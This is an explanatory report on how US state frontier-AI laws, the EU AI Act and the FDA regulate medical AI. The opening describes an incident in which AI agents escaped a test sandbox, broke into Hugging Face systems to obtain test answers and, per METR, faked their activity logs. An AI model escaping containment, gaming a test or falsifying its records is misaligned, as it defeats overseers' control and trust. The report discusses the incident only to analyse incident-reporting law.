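An incident in the summer of 2026 suggests that whether an event must be reported depends heavily on injury. Agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Around 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

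Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had explained why this was likely. Three of the four reporting categories require actual harm of a specified kind, and nobody had been hurt. The fourth, deception, has several requirements that must all be met, and they thought increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest to show. They also noted that nobody outside the company yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The evaluation group METR later reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception but does not settle whether catastrophic risk increased.

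Most near misses in hospitals therefore go unreported under the frontier laws. If a nurse notices the forged order and stops the infusion, there is no bodily injury, and the developer has to report only if the agent's behaviour meets every part of the deception test. Arnold and Llerena argue that loss of control should be reportable even without harm, because reporting is meant to reveal dangers before people get hurt.

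The developer, not the hospital, has the duty to report, though members of the public may also send reports to the state. The developer's safety framework must also describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The developer should therefore have some plan for a loss of control that injures one patient, even though its catastrophic-risk assessments need not cover harm on that scale.

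### A drug-research model that helps someone make a weapon

The medical scenario that the state frontier laws address most directly is one in which a drug company licenses a general frontier model for its chemists and someone with access uses it to develop a chemical weapon. The laws cover "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon, even if the developer and the drug company intended the model for medicine.

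Most of the protection comes before any attack happens. A large developer must assess whether its model could give this kind of help and describe in its framework how it reduces the risk. The test at that stage is whether a mass-casualty attack is foreseeable. SB 53's findings mention biological attacks, so a developer would struggle to call that danger unforeseeable.

Reporting is more limited. If police seize the weapon before anyone uses it, the category for harm from a catastrophic risk does not apply, because no such harm has occurred. If the weapon injures five people, whether the category applies depends on when such a risk has "materialized". Arnold and Llerena treat the category as requiring harm on the scale used to define catastrophic risk, more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. A broader reading is possible because the category refers to "harm" without repeating those numbers,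 and a small attack can result from the same danger that made a large one foreseeable. The narrower reading fits the word "materialization" better, but it would leave a small but successful chemical attack unreported unless another category applied.

The exclusion for public information may also matter if the model only repeated a method from a published textbook, because its developer could argue that the information was already available in substantially similar form. That argument would be much harder to make if the model had designed a new compound, combined scattered findings into a working plan or corrected the user's failed attempts. The exclusion refers to information, and practical help with a particular problem goes beyond information that anyone could look up.

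The kind of model can reverse the result. If the drug company used a specialised molecular model that is not a frontier model, the state laws would impose no duties for that model, even if it helped to kill thousands. If a general frontier model merely operated the specialised one, the general model's developer might rely on the exclusion for combined software, and the dispute would be over whether the general model materially contributed to the harm.

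### The objection that the laws set no minimum standard

Critics object that developers write the rules against which the states judge them. The laws list the subjects a framework must cover but do not set a limit on risk or specify which tests a model must pass or when a company must withhold it. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of a violation by promising less. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions", whereas the analysis's benchmark calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

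Fortune (2026) reported an early dispute over this kind of promise, in which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without special safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. The alleged failure could breach SB 53 only because OpenAI had written that commitment into its framework.

New York came closer to setting a minimum standard. Its original act would have prohibited the release of a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but the 2026 amendment dropped that ban. Business groups have also complained about missing standards. Akerman quotes the head of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, who called the Illinois audit regime "all liability and no standards". The group does not want untested auditors to judge its members without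 standards, whereas the critics want standards so that the state can hold developers to them.

Another objection is that the laws don't cover ordinary harm. A developer could comply with every provision even if its model gave dangerous advice to thousands of patients in separate cases.

Defenders can answer that legislators wrote these laws for dangers that no sector regulator was responsible for, such as a general model helping to build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. Medical devices, drugs and hospitals already have regulators, and health law still applies, so wrong doses aren't permitted just because the frontier laws don't mention them. Didech, the Illinois sponsor, said that federal regulation would be better but that states had "no choice but to step in" because Congress had not acted.

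This is a good answer to the complaint about ordinary harm if health regulators can act on the fault. It does little to answer the complaint about standards, which applies equally to weapons and loss of control. California's government now accepts part of that criticism. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and widen incident reporting. The recommendations focus on catastrophic harm and control of the most powerful systems, so even if the legislature adopts them all, the new standards are unlikely to specify how accurately a model must calculate a dose.

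## How the EU AI Act passes duties from model provider to device maker to hospital

From August 2028, the EU's AI Act will cover the accuracy of a dose calculator, which the American frontier laws do not. Under the Act, a "provider" develops a model or product and markets it, or puts it to use, under its own name. An application developer that sells an AI device is therefore a provider, and the hospital that buys the device is a deployer.

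### The model provider's duties

The Act uses "general-purpose AI model" to mean roughly a foundation model. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the provider of such a model must prepare one set of documents for regulators and another for companies that intend to build the model into their own products. The first set covers training, testing and evaluation results, and the provider must give it to regulators on request. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that the second set must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

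*Annex XII*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum documentation that a model provider must give a device maker that builds on its model. The documentation must include a general description of the model, the acceptable-use policy, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. The list does not include error rates on medical tasks, so the device maker will have to measure for itself how often the model misreads a potassium level, for example. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from these documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

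Article 55 places further duties on providers of models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure, and evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses.

The EU's duty to report serious incidents may cover much more harm to patients than its American counterparts. A serious incident includes "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health", according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The definition doesn't require at least 50 victims or list the ways the harm must occur. If a faulty model update led to wrong doses, it would probably be reportable in the EU after one death, while an American developer probably wouldn't have to report it under the state frontier laws. The EU duty seems to cover model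 providers as well as device makers, because Article 55 also uses the term "serious incident" for model providers. A provider could object that the definition refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, and that reporting is therefore the device maker's job, but this objection looks weak given the wording of Article 55.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. In New York, the maximum for a first violation is $1 million.

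A company can owe these duties without licensing its model to anyone. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider that builds its model into its own product and sells that product has generally placed the model on the market too. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but only if they do not affect people's rights and the model poses no systemic risk. A hospital group that trained its own general model for use on its wards could hardly show that this use does not affect patients' rights.

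### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

American law does not settle whether a hospital that fine-tunes a frontier model becomes a frontier developer. In the EU, under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification used more than one third of the original training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as an exception, because companies that fine-tune a model do not usually become providers.

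Companies often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model, so the guidelines include fallback thresholds. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, because 10^23 is the level at which the guidelines start treating a model as general-purpose. The hospital's fine-tuning run from the earlier example used 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is far below all of these thresholds.

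| Original model | Threshold for the fine-tuner | Run of 1.2 × 10^21 as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 6.7 × 10^25 | 0.002% |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.04% |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3.6% |

To pass even the lowest threshold with the same 100-billion-parameter model, the hospital would need to train it on about 56 billion tokens, or 5.6 million patient records. A national health service might have that many. If it passed the threshold, it would take on the model provider's duties only for its modification. For example, it would add details of the new training data to the existing documentation.

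The one-third rule determines who is responsible for the model, but not who is responsible for a medical product. The treatment-planning company will almost certainly stay below the threshold and still be the provider of a high-risk device, because the rules for devices have no compute threshold.

### Which medical products are high-risk

activeMind.legal's *Article 6* explains that an AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment before sale. For medical devices, the third party is a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to check products against EU law. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* finds that the vast majority of AI devices and laboratory tests need this assessment, so they are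 automatically high-risk.

How the AI Act applies to medical AI depends mostly on the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which counts software as a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a wooden stick, which is a food accessory in an ice lolly but a medical device when a doctor uses an identical one to hold down a patient's tongue. The regulation sorts devices into four classes by risk. The examples below come from the same study.

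| Class | Example of software | Who checks it | High-risk under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a device | General chatbot | Nobody, under device law | Not by this route |
| I | Fertility calculator that uses a validated algorithm | The maker itself | Normally not |
| IIa | List of recommended cancer treatments based on a patient's history | Notified body, limited review of documents | Yes |
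| IIb | App that detects abnormal heartbeats and contacts clinicians | Notified body, with audits | Yes |
| III | Image analysis for treatment decisions in acute stroke | Notified body, full audits | Yes |

Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is Class IIa by default. It is Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health or make surgery necessary, and Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. The treatment-planning product will therefore be at least Class IIa. Because a wrong cancer treatment plan can cause death, its maker should not assume that the study's example determines the product's class.

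Under the 2026 Omnibus, AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A feature that rearranges the menus on a scanner should therefore fall outside the high-risk class, while one that sets the radiation dose should remain in it. The change has little effect on software that is itself the medical device, because such software can be high-risk without being a safety component.

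The European Commission has tried to clarify the test in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026). According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the Commission interprets the conformity assessment condition broadly in the draft, covering more products than businesses may have assumed. The law firm Freshfields points to another passage, under which a system's intended purpose may include high-risk uses that its provider has not excluded, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. This would give chatbot companies a good reason to exclude medical use in their terms.

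### How design choices decide a chatbot's status

Marsfeldt and colleagues analysed a chatbot that supports stroke survivors after they leave hospital. Two design researchers drew up ten questions that any designer of such a product must answer, and assessed the possible answers against EU law. Four legal scholars then reviewed the results over three rounds until everyone agreed, and a stroke clinician checked whether they made clinical sense. The results are expert interpretation, so a regulator could take a different view of any example.

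Whether a product counts as a medical device can depend more on who it is for than on what it tells them. An app that tells the general public that a daily walk improves wellbeing normally falls outside device law. The same advice may count as treatment if the app is for stroke survivors and presents walking as a way to recover movement. A hospital that gives patients a chatbot at discharge as part of their follow-up care should assume that the chatbot is a device, even if it provides only general information.

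The wording of a chatbot's answer can also affect whether it counts as a medical device. Suppose a patient asks whether to take a blood thinner in the morning, and the medical record specifies noon. A chatbot that repeats the entry is probably only displaying information. If it replies "No, you are supposed to take that at noon", it is correcting the patient's treatment, which may help to make it a device. A chatbot that supports treatment decisions is at least Class IIa, even if a human reviews its answers.

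Some of these distinctions give designers poor incentives. A chatbot that collects recovery questionnaires for a research registry is not a medical device, but the questionnaires may ask about suicidal thoughts. If a patient reports them and the chatbot replies with a standard message and a helpline number, it generally still isn't a device. If it automatically alerts a clinician, it becomes one, probably in Class IIb. A maker might choose the weaker safeguard to avoid certification, although Marsfeldt and colleagues note that ignoring the patient's report altogether could expose the maker to negligence claims.

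Using a language model makes compliance harder for a chatbot's maker, who must prove more because the replies are not fixed beforehand, but it does not by itself make the chatbot a medical device. A chatbot that follows only fixed rules is not AI under the Act, and its maker can check every reply in advance. Chatbots that retrieve answers from a library of approved documents fall in between. One such product, Prof. Valmed, obtained a Class IIb certificate for supporting diagnosis and treatment. The insulin app UpDoc would count as AI in Europe despite its locked dose formula, because a language model handles the conversation.

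### What the device maker must do and what it can demand from suppliers

The provider of a high-risk device must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, design for human oversight, and monitor the product after sale. The device must also reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. The Act does not set a figure, so a notified body will have to judge whether a device's error rate is acceptable for its use. Taylor Wessing advises makers to add these requirements to the quality system they already run under device law.

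The notified body checks compliance with both laws in one procedure. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets bodies that already certify devices assess AI requirements too if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028. Any shortage of designated bodies would appear just before the duties begin.

Device makers that use another company's model must show that their product is robust and its data are suitable, but the supplier holds most of the evidence. The official text of *Article 25*, as amended and published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires the maker and the supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the maker needs to comply. The Omnibus explicitly added AI models to the supplies covered and made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

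The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools from the written agreement, but the exemption excludes general-purpose models. A start-up that downloads an open general-purpose model may therefore need a written agreement with the model's provider, even if the two have never been in contact. A standard document published with the weights might be enough, though the Act doesn't confirm this.

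National authorities supervise AI medical devices, even when one company makes both the model and the device. The Commission's AI Office is the only supervisor for most other AI products that a company builds on its own model. If OpenAI offered a health chatbot in Europe, the responsible regulator would depend on whether the chatbot was a medical device.

### The hospital's duties

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a hospital must use a high-risk device according to its instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior doctor who is not allowed to overrule the device probably lacks that authority. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the device's purpose. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell affected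 staff and their representatives about the device before using it.

The hospital must also report problems back up the supply chain. If it has reason to think the device may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the device and inform the maker or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the maker, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Other laws, including the EU's new Product Liability Directive, govern compensation for the injured patient.

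Article 26 requires a hospital to tell patients when a high-risk AI system helps make decisions about them, but only for uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes emergency triage but not tumour detection devices, which are high-risk because of device law. Privacy law may still require the hospital to inform the patient in those cases.

A hospital whose doctors use a general chatbot for diagnosis has few duties under the Act if the chatbot is not high-risk. It must still take measures to improve its staff's understanding of AI, but the Omnibus removed the requirement to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

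### How a hospital or vendor becomes a provider

Under Article 25, an organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that sells a vendor's high-risk device under its own brand therefore becomes the provider, though a contract can allocate the duties differently.

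A modification is substantial if the maker did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Fine-tuning a certified device on local patient records could easily qualify, even if it took little computing. Adjusting a setting that the maker built in and tested would not qualify.

A hospital using a general chatbot is most likely to take on a device maker's duties by accident if it changes the chatbot's purpose. A doctor who asks one clinical question probably doesn't change it, but a hospital probably does if it writes standing instructions for the chatbot, connects it to patient records and tells every ward to use it for diagnosis. If the result is a device that needs third-party assessment, the hospital has all the duties of a device maker.

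The original provider must then normally help by supplying documentation, disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing. It has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A hospital that ignored this restriction would take on the maker's duties but lack the information the maker has about the system. The hospital could still request the model documents under Article 53, but they would contain little about clinical performance.

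Hospitals that build devices in-house are providers too, because the Act treats supplying a system for "own use" as putting it into service. It is less clear whether their devices are high-risk, because the Medical Device Regulation exempts devices from most of its requirements, including certification, if a hospital makes and uses them within the same legal entity. To qualify, the hospital must document its work, must not manufacture on an industrial scale, and must justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs.

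A device that a hospital makes for its own use needs no third-party assessment, so it seems to fail the second condition for high-risk status under Article 6(1). This is the more natural reading, but the Commission interprets that condition broadly, so a hospital can't safely rely on this reading for a tool that would need a certificate if the hospital sold it. The hospital also loses its exemption from device law once it supplies the tool to a neighbouring clinic that is a separate legal entity.

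### Agents do not fit the roles well

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes real supply chains as often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles allow for. AI agents add to this problem because their behaviour can change after certification. An agent that stores past cases in memory may handle a drug order differently in June than it did when the notified body tested it in January.

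The legal question is whether that change is an adaptation the maker planned for or a substantial modification that requires a new assessment. If it is a modification, it is unclear whether the maker caused it by designing the memory or the hospital caused it by supplying the cases. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026. The paper concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if changes in its behaviour cannot be traced.

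That conclusion would not rule out every hospital agent. A maker could restrict an agent's memory, record each of its actions and retest it at set intervals. Nannini and colleagues recommend starting with a complete list of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For an agent that drafts medication orders, the list would include every record it can read and every order it can change.

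### The timetable after the postponement

The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to begin (Garrigues, *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, 2026). Legislators said they delayed those duties because technical standards were late and national authorities were not yet in place.

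| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine model providers |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission acts that limit duplicate duties; models already on sale before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses in Annex III, such as emergency triage |
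| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

A triage product that is also a medical device falls into both high-risk categories, so its maker would be wise to prepare for the earlier compliance date.

Devices already on the market in August 2028 will not have to comply until their design changes significantly, and the maker can keep selling new units of the same device. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid changing the design, which is easier for a small image classifier than for a product that depends on another company's general model. If the supplier retires that model, switching to a new one may well be a significant enough change to end the exemption. If public hospitals count as public authorities, systems intended for them must comply by the 2030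 deadline even if the design never changes.

### The dispute over double regulation

The device industry wanted to avoid the AI Act's high-risk rules. Taylor Wessing reports that the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. Most of the Act does not apply directly to Section B products, such as aircraft; the sector's own law incorporates the Act's requirements instead. The final compromise moved only machinery, so medical devices remain subject to both device law and the AI Act's full high-risk rules.

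MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) criticises the overlap between the AI Act and device law, and sets out the industry's preference for a single route through device law. The overlap is real, since device law already requires risk management, a quality system, technical documentation, clinical evidence and monitoring after sale, and a notified body already examines most of the products concerned. A second set of requirements on the same subjects can cost a small company a lot of money without making its product safer. According to the Omnibus, late standards have made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected.

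The case for keeping both laws rests on risks particular to AI, which the legislators list as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, attacks by outsiders and lack of transparency. They argue that the AI Act adds to product law without duplicating it. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* says the extra layer significantly raises expectations for safety, accountability and patient protection. For example, an average result in a clinical study could hide that a model performs worse on darker skin, but the Act requires the maker to examine its data for bias.

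The industry has the better argument on paperwork. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which duplicate duties it will limit. If it does this well, much of the duplication could end a year before the device rules start. Makers cannot count on that yet, because no limit may lower the Act's overall level of protection.

The defenders have a stronger case on the hospital's duties. Device law mainly binds manufacturers, while Article 26 binds the organisation that uses the device on patients. The Commission's power to remove duplicates covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it cannot affect Article 26, but moving device law to Section B could. The Omnibus requires machinery law to take over many of the AI Act's duties for makers, but not Article 26.

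This dispute continues in a separate revision of the device regulations, which the Commission proposed in December 2025. The proposal would make device law the main regime for AI devices, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*. If legislators adopt it without replacing Article 26, hospitals might no longer have the Act's specific duties to keep a device's logs, stop using it when it appears dangerous and give staff the authority to overrule it.

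## What the FDA asks when a medical device runs on someone else's model

The FDA does not apply a compute threshold. A company that sells a device is responsible for the whole device, including any model that another company trained. But much medical software never reaches the agency, because Congress excluded some of it from the definition of a device.

### When software is a medical device

Software is a device in US law if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress added section 520(o) to the device statute, which takes certain software out of that definition. The agency's current reading of the part on clinical decision support is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version on 6 January, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. Software escapes device law only if it meets all four of these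 criteria:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional, or gives that professional recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that nobody has to rely primarily on the software.

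Typical examples are drug-interaction alerts, order sets that follow guidelines and ranked lists of treatment options, according to the CITI Program, a research-training provider. The 2022 guidance required such software to offer more than one option. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

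The FDA now tolerates software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the agency does not define that phrase. The insurer Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* notes that such software is still technically a regulated product, and that the FDA has only chosen not to enforce the rules against it. A later FDA leadership could reverse that choice without Congress.

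### The diagnosis and treatment-planning tools

A general chatbot does not become a medical device when a hospital doctor types symptoms into it, because the developer's intended purpose stays the same. If a vendor sells the same model to hospitals as a diagnostic assistant, the intended purpose is medical, and whether the product is a device depends on the four criteria. An assistant that reads typed notes and returns a list of possible conditions, with reasons and references for each, probably qualifies for the exclusion. It does not qualify if it also interprets the patient's chest X-ray. Many general models accept images, so the vendor would have to block X-ray interpretation or accept that it is selling a device.

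The criterion on independent review is hard for language models to meet, because a model's explanation of its recommendation is also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached it. A doctor can more easily check a tool that quotes the relevant guideline and the patient's results, because the doctor can then judge the recommendation without trusting the model's explanation.

The treatment-planning company has less freedom under FDA policy. If its product lists several treatments with the evidence for each, it may fall outside device law. If it proposes one plan, it is a device, and the FDA's policy of not enforcing device requirements applies only where just one option is clinically appropriate. Many cancers have several accepted treatments, so the company could not rely on that policy for its whole product. A version that places orders itself would also be a device, because it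 does more than support a professional's decision.

The EU classifies a list of recommended cancer treatments as a Class IIa device, so the company would need a notified body's certificate to sell the list there, even though it could sell the same list in the US without device review.

### Health chatbots that model developers sell to the public

The decision-support exclusion covers only software for health professionals. A chatbot for patients, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, stays outside device law only if its developer offers it for a purpose that isn't legally medical, such as general information or wellness. The FDA loosened its wellness policy in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, the agency will not focus on wellness products that measure things like blood glucose or blood pressure if they meet certain criteria. The diabetes company Dexcom had already added a generative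 AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024, and said the feature's personalised wellness recommendations needed no FDA submission.

The FDA does not currently oversee commercial chatbots, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026. A general chatbot can therefore answer a question about insulin doses without FDA review, while UpDoc's maker needed clearance for an app in which a fixed formula sets the dose. This difference gives model developers a reason to keep describing their health products as informational. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that commercial chatbots are among the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

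A developer cannot rely on its product claims alone when assessing whether a function is a device. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) advises companies to look at realistic outputs and conversations as well. That is prudent advice for a product that connects to a user's medical records and discusses their test results.

### The grid in the August 2026 discussion paper

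On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions about devices that use generative AI. The paper is not guidance and is not binding. The FDA's page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, leaves open whether the agency would need new legal authority to do what the paper describes. Formal policy could be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to an action plan in 2021 and to key guidance only years after that.

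The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on this axis: giving information without directing anyone, giving information that directs an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting autonomously. The other axis measures the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

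A score for a patient's future risk of heart disease only provides information, while a strongly worded message to go to an emergency department directs an action. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low risk because a mistake does little harm. Advice on adjusting long-acting insulin is high risk, even though it is also only information. Among functions that take action, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

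The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive, and a specific, personal answer could direct a patient without using the word "should". A conversation may also begin with general facts and end with an instruction, so the agency would assess realistic conversations from start to finish. It is considering whether functions for patients should sit higher on the grid, since patients are less able to spot a mistake. Measurements might also move up, because even a doctor often cannot tell whether a reading is wrong.

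Covington identifies three gaps in the grid. It does not determine whether a function is a device, and the FDA does not explain how the grid relates to the three legal classes of device or how much evidence each part of the grid would require. The treatment-planning company can place its product on the grid, but it can't tell from that how large a study it would need.

### Ten benchmarks and five kinds of clinical test

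Nobody can test every question a patient might ask, so the FDA borrows from how doctors are assessed, with exams first and supervised practice afterwards. The exam stage, which the FDA calls benchmarking, would draw on ten elements, and the maker would use those that suit the device's purpose and risk. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells this kind of testing, has written the fullest public account of the ten elements.

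| Area | Element | What a test might examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | Whether the device sends a patient to emergency care soon enough, without sending everyone |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Whether manipulation or hidden instructions can push it outside its purpose, and whether it refuses too much |
| Safety | Uncertainty | Whether it sounds confident when the evidence is disputed or out of date |
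| Clinical skill | Knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications and drug interactions |
| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, and settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical skill | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Plain language, empathy, and whether users come to trust it too much |
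| Generalisability | Reliability | Consistency across repeated runs, rewording and long conversations |
| Generalisability | Patient groups | Performance across demographics, accents, dialects and reading levels |
| Agents only | Multi-step action | Noticing when a tool fails, and stopping for a human before an irreversible step |

A model may score well on a public medical test because its training data already contained the questions. The FDA lists this contamination among the weaknesses of public benchmarks and asks whether independent bodies could keep test sets secret. Graders would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model developer, whether they were experts or language models. Under that principle, a frontier developer could not use its model to grade a device built on the same model.

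Good benchmark results may not carry over to a busy clinic, so the FDA adds a second stage called clinical confirmation. It describes five approaches, in rising order of rigour and patient exposure:

- running the device on real inputs from past patients
- shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside live care but staff do not see its outputs
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
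- clinicians' review of the device's performance on real cases
- a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. Where there is no single right answer, a device might be compared with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a typical clinician in practice. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FDA also asks whether the fair comparison is sometimes with the care a patient would get without the device, which may be none. A triage tool that performs worse than a specialist might still help patients in a town where the wait for a specialist is four months.

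In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a device-law critique, Lenz (2026) observes that the two stages amount to verification and validation, which device makers already do. Lenz finds that the FDA does not discuss the more basic question of how to write a specification for a product whose outputs vary. Makers derive their pass marks from that specification, which sets out what the device should do.

### Accepting less certainty before sale in exchange for monitoring

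The FDA also asks whether it should sometimes accept, before sale, more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift, a gradual change in performance as patients, data or the model change.

Innolitics has argued for this trade since 2024. It reasons that a study before sale tests one version on one population and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring can catch failures that no study would predict. A study can also miss rare failures. If a device gives dangerous advice in a proportion p of conversations, the chance of seeing at least one case in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 1,000, a study of 300 conversations has about a 26% chance of finding any.

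The same formula shows how much monitoring the trade would require. Clinicians who review 200 conversations a month have an 18% chance of seeing a dangerous one, even if they recognise every mistake. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 3,000. If the device holds 100,000 conversations a month, around 100 patients will receive dangerous advice every month until someone notices. The FDA asks whether software could do some of the checking, but someone would then have to evaluate that software.

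Lenz doubts that the FDA would actually accept less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards. The agency has suggested in earlier guidance that data collected after sale could fill gaps in the evidence, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept this. Lenz also thinks that the ideas on monitoring may require new legal authority, while those on testing before sale seem to fit existing processes. Without that authority, the exchange would be risky, because the FDA might be unable to compel the monitoring that was supposed to replace the evidence it gave up.

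### Why the finished device is judged and not the model

The evaluation would cover "the final user-facing device", configured as patients or clinicians will use it. The maker's instructions, the documents the software retrieves, its safety filters and its screen design all affect the answer, so two products built on the same model can perform very differently. A frontier model's score on a medical exam therefore cannot replace a test of the product.

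The model's developer usually has no duties under medical device rules. An FDA paper for its digital health advisory committee said foundation models "may not themselves be medical devices" and that developers intend to change them rapidly. The device maker has all the duties, though it may know little about the model's training data, weaknesses or next update. Doctors and hospitals have asked for model developers to share more of the responsibility.

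UpDoc shows how a maker can limit this problem through the design of its device. The company used the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case an older insulin calculator called d-Nav. Both devices fall under a regulation written for lung-function calculators.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc (file K253281) marks clinical studies as "not applicable". The evidence was software documentation and usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. The summary refers to a "Conversation Service" but does not mention a language model, and it gives no figure for how often that service misrecords a blood-sugar reading. As one safeguard against a bad conversation, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention if they report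 a symptom that the clinician's protocol does not cover, according to the company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter.

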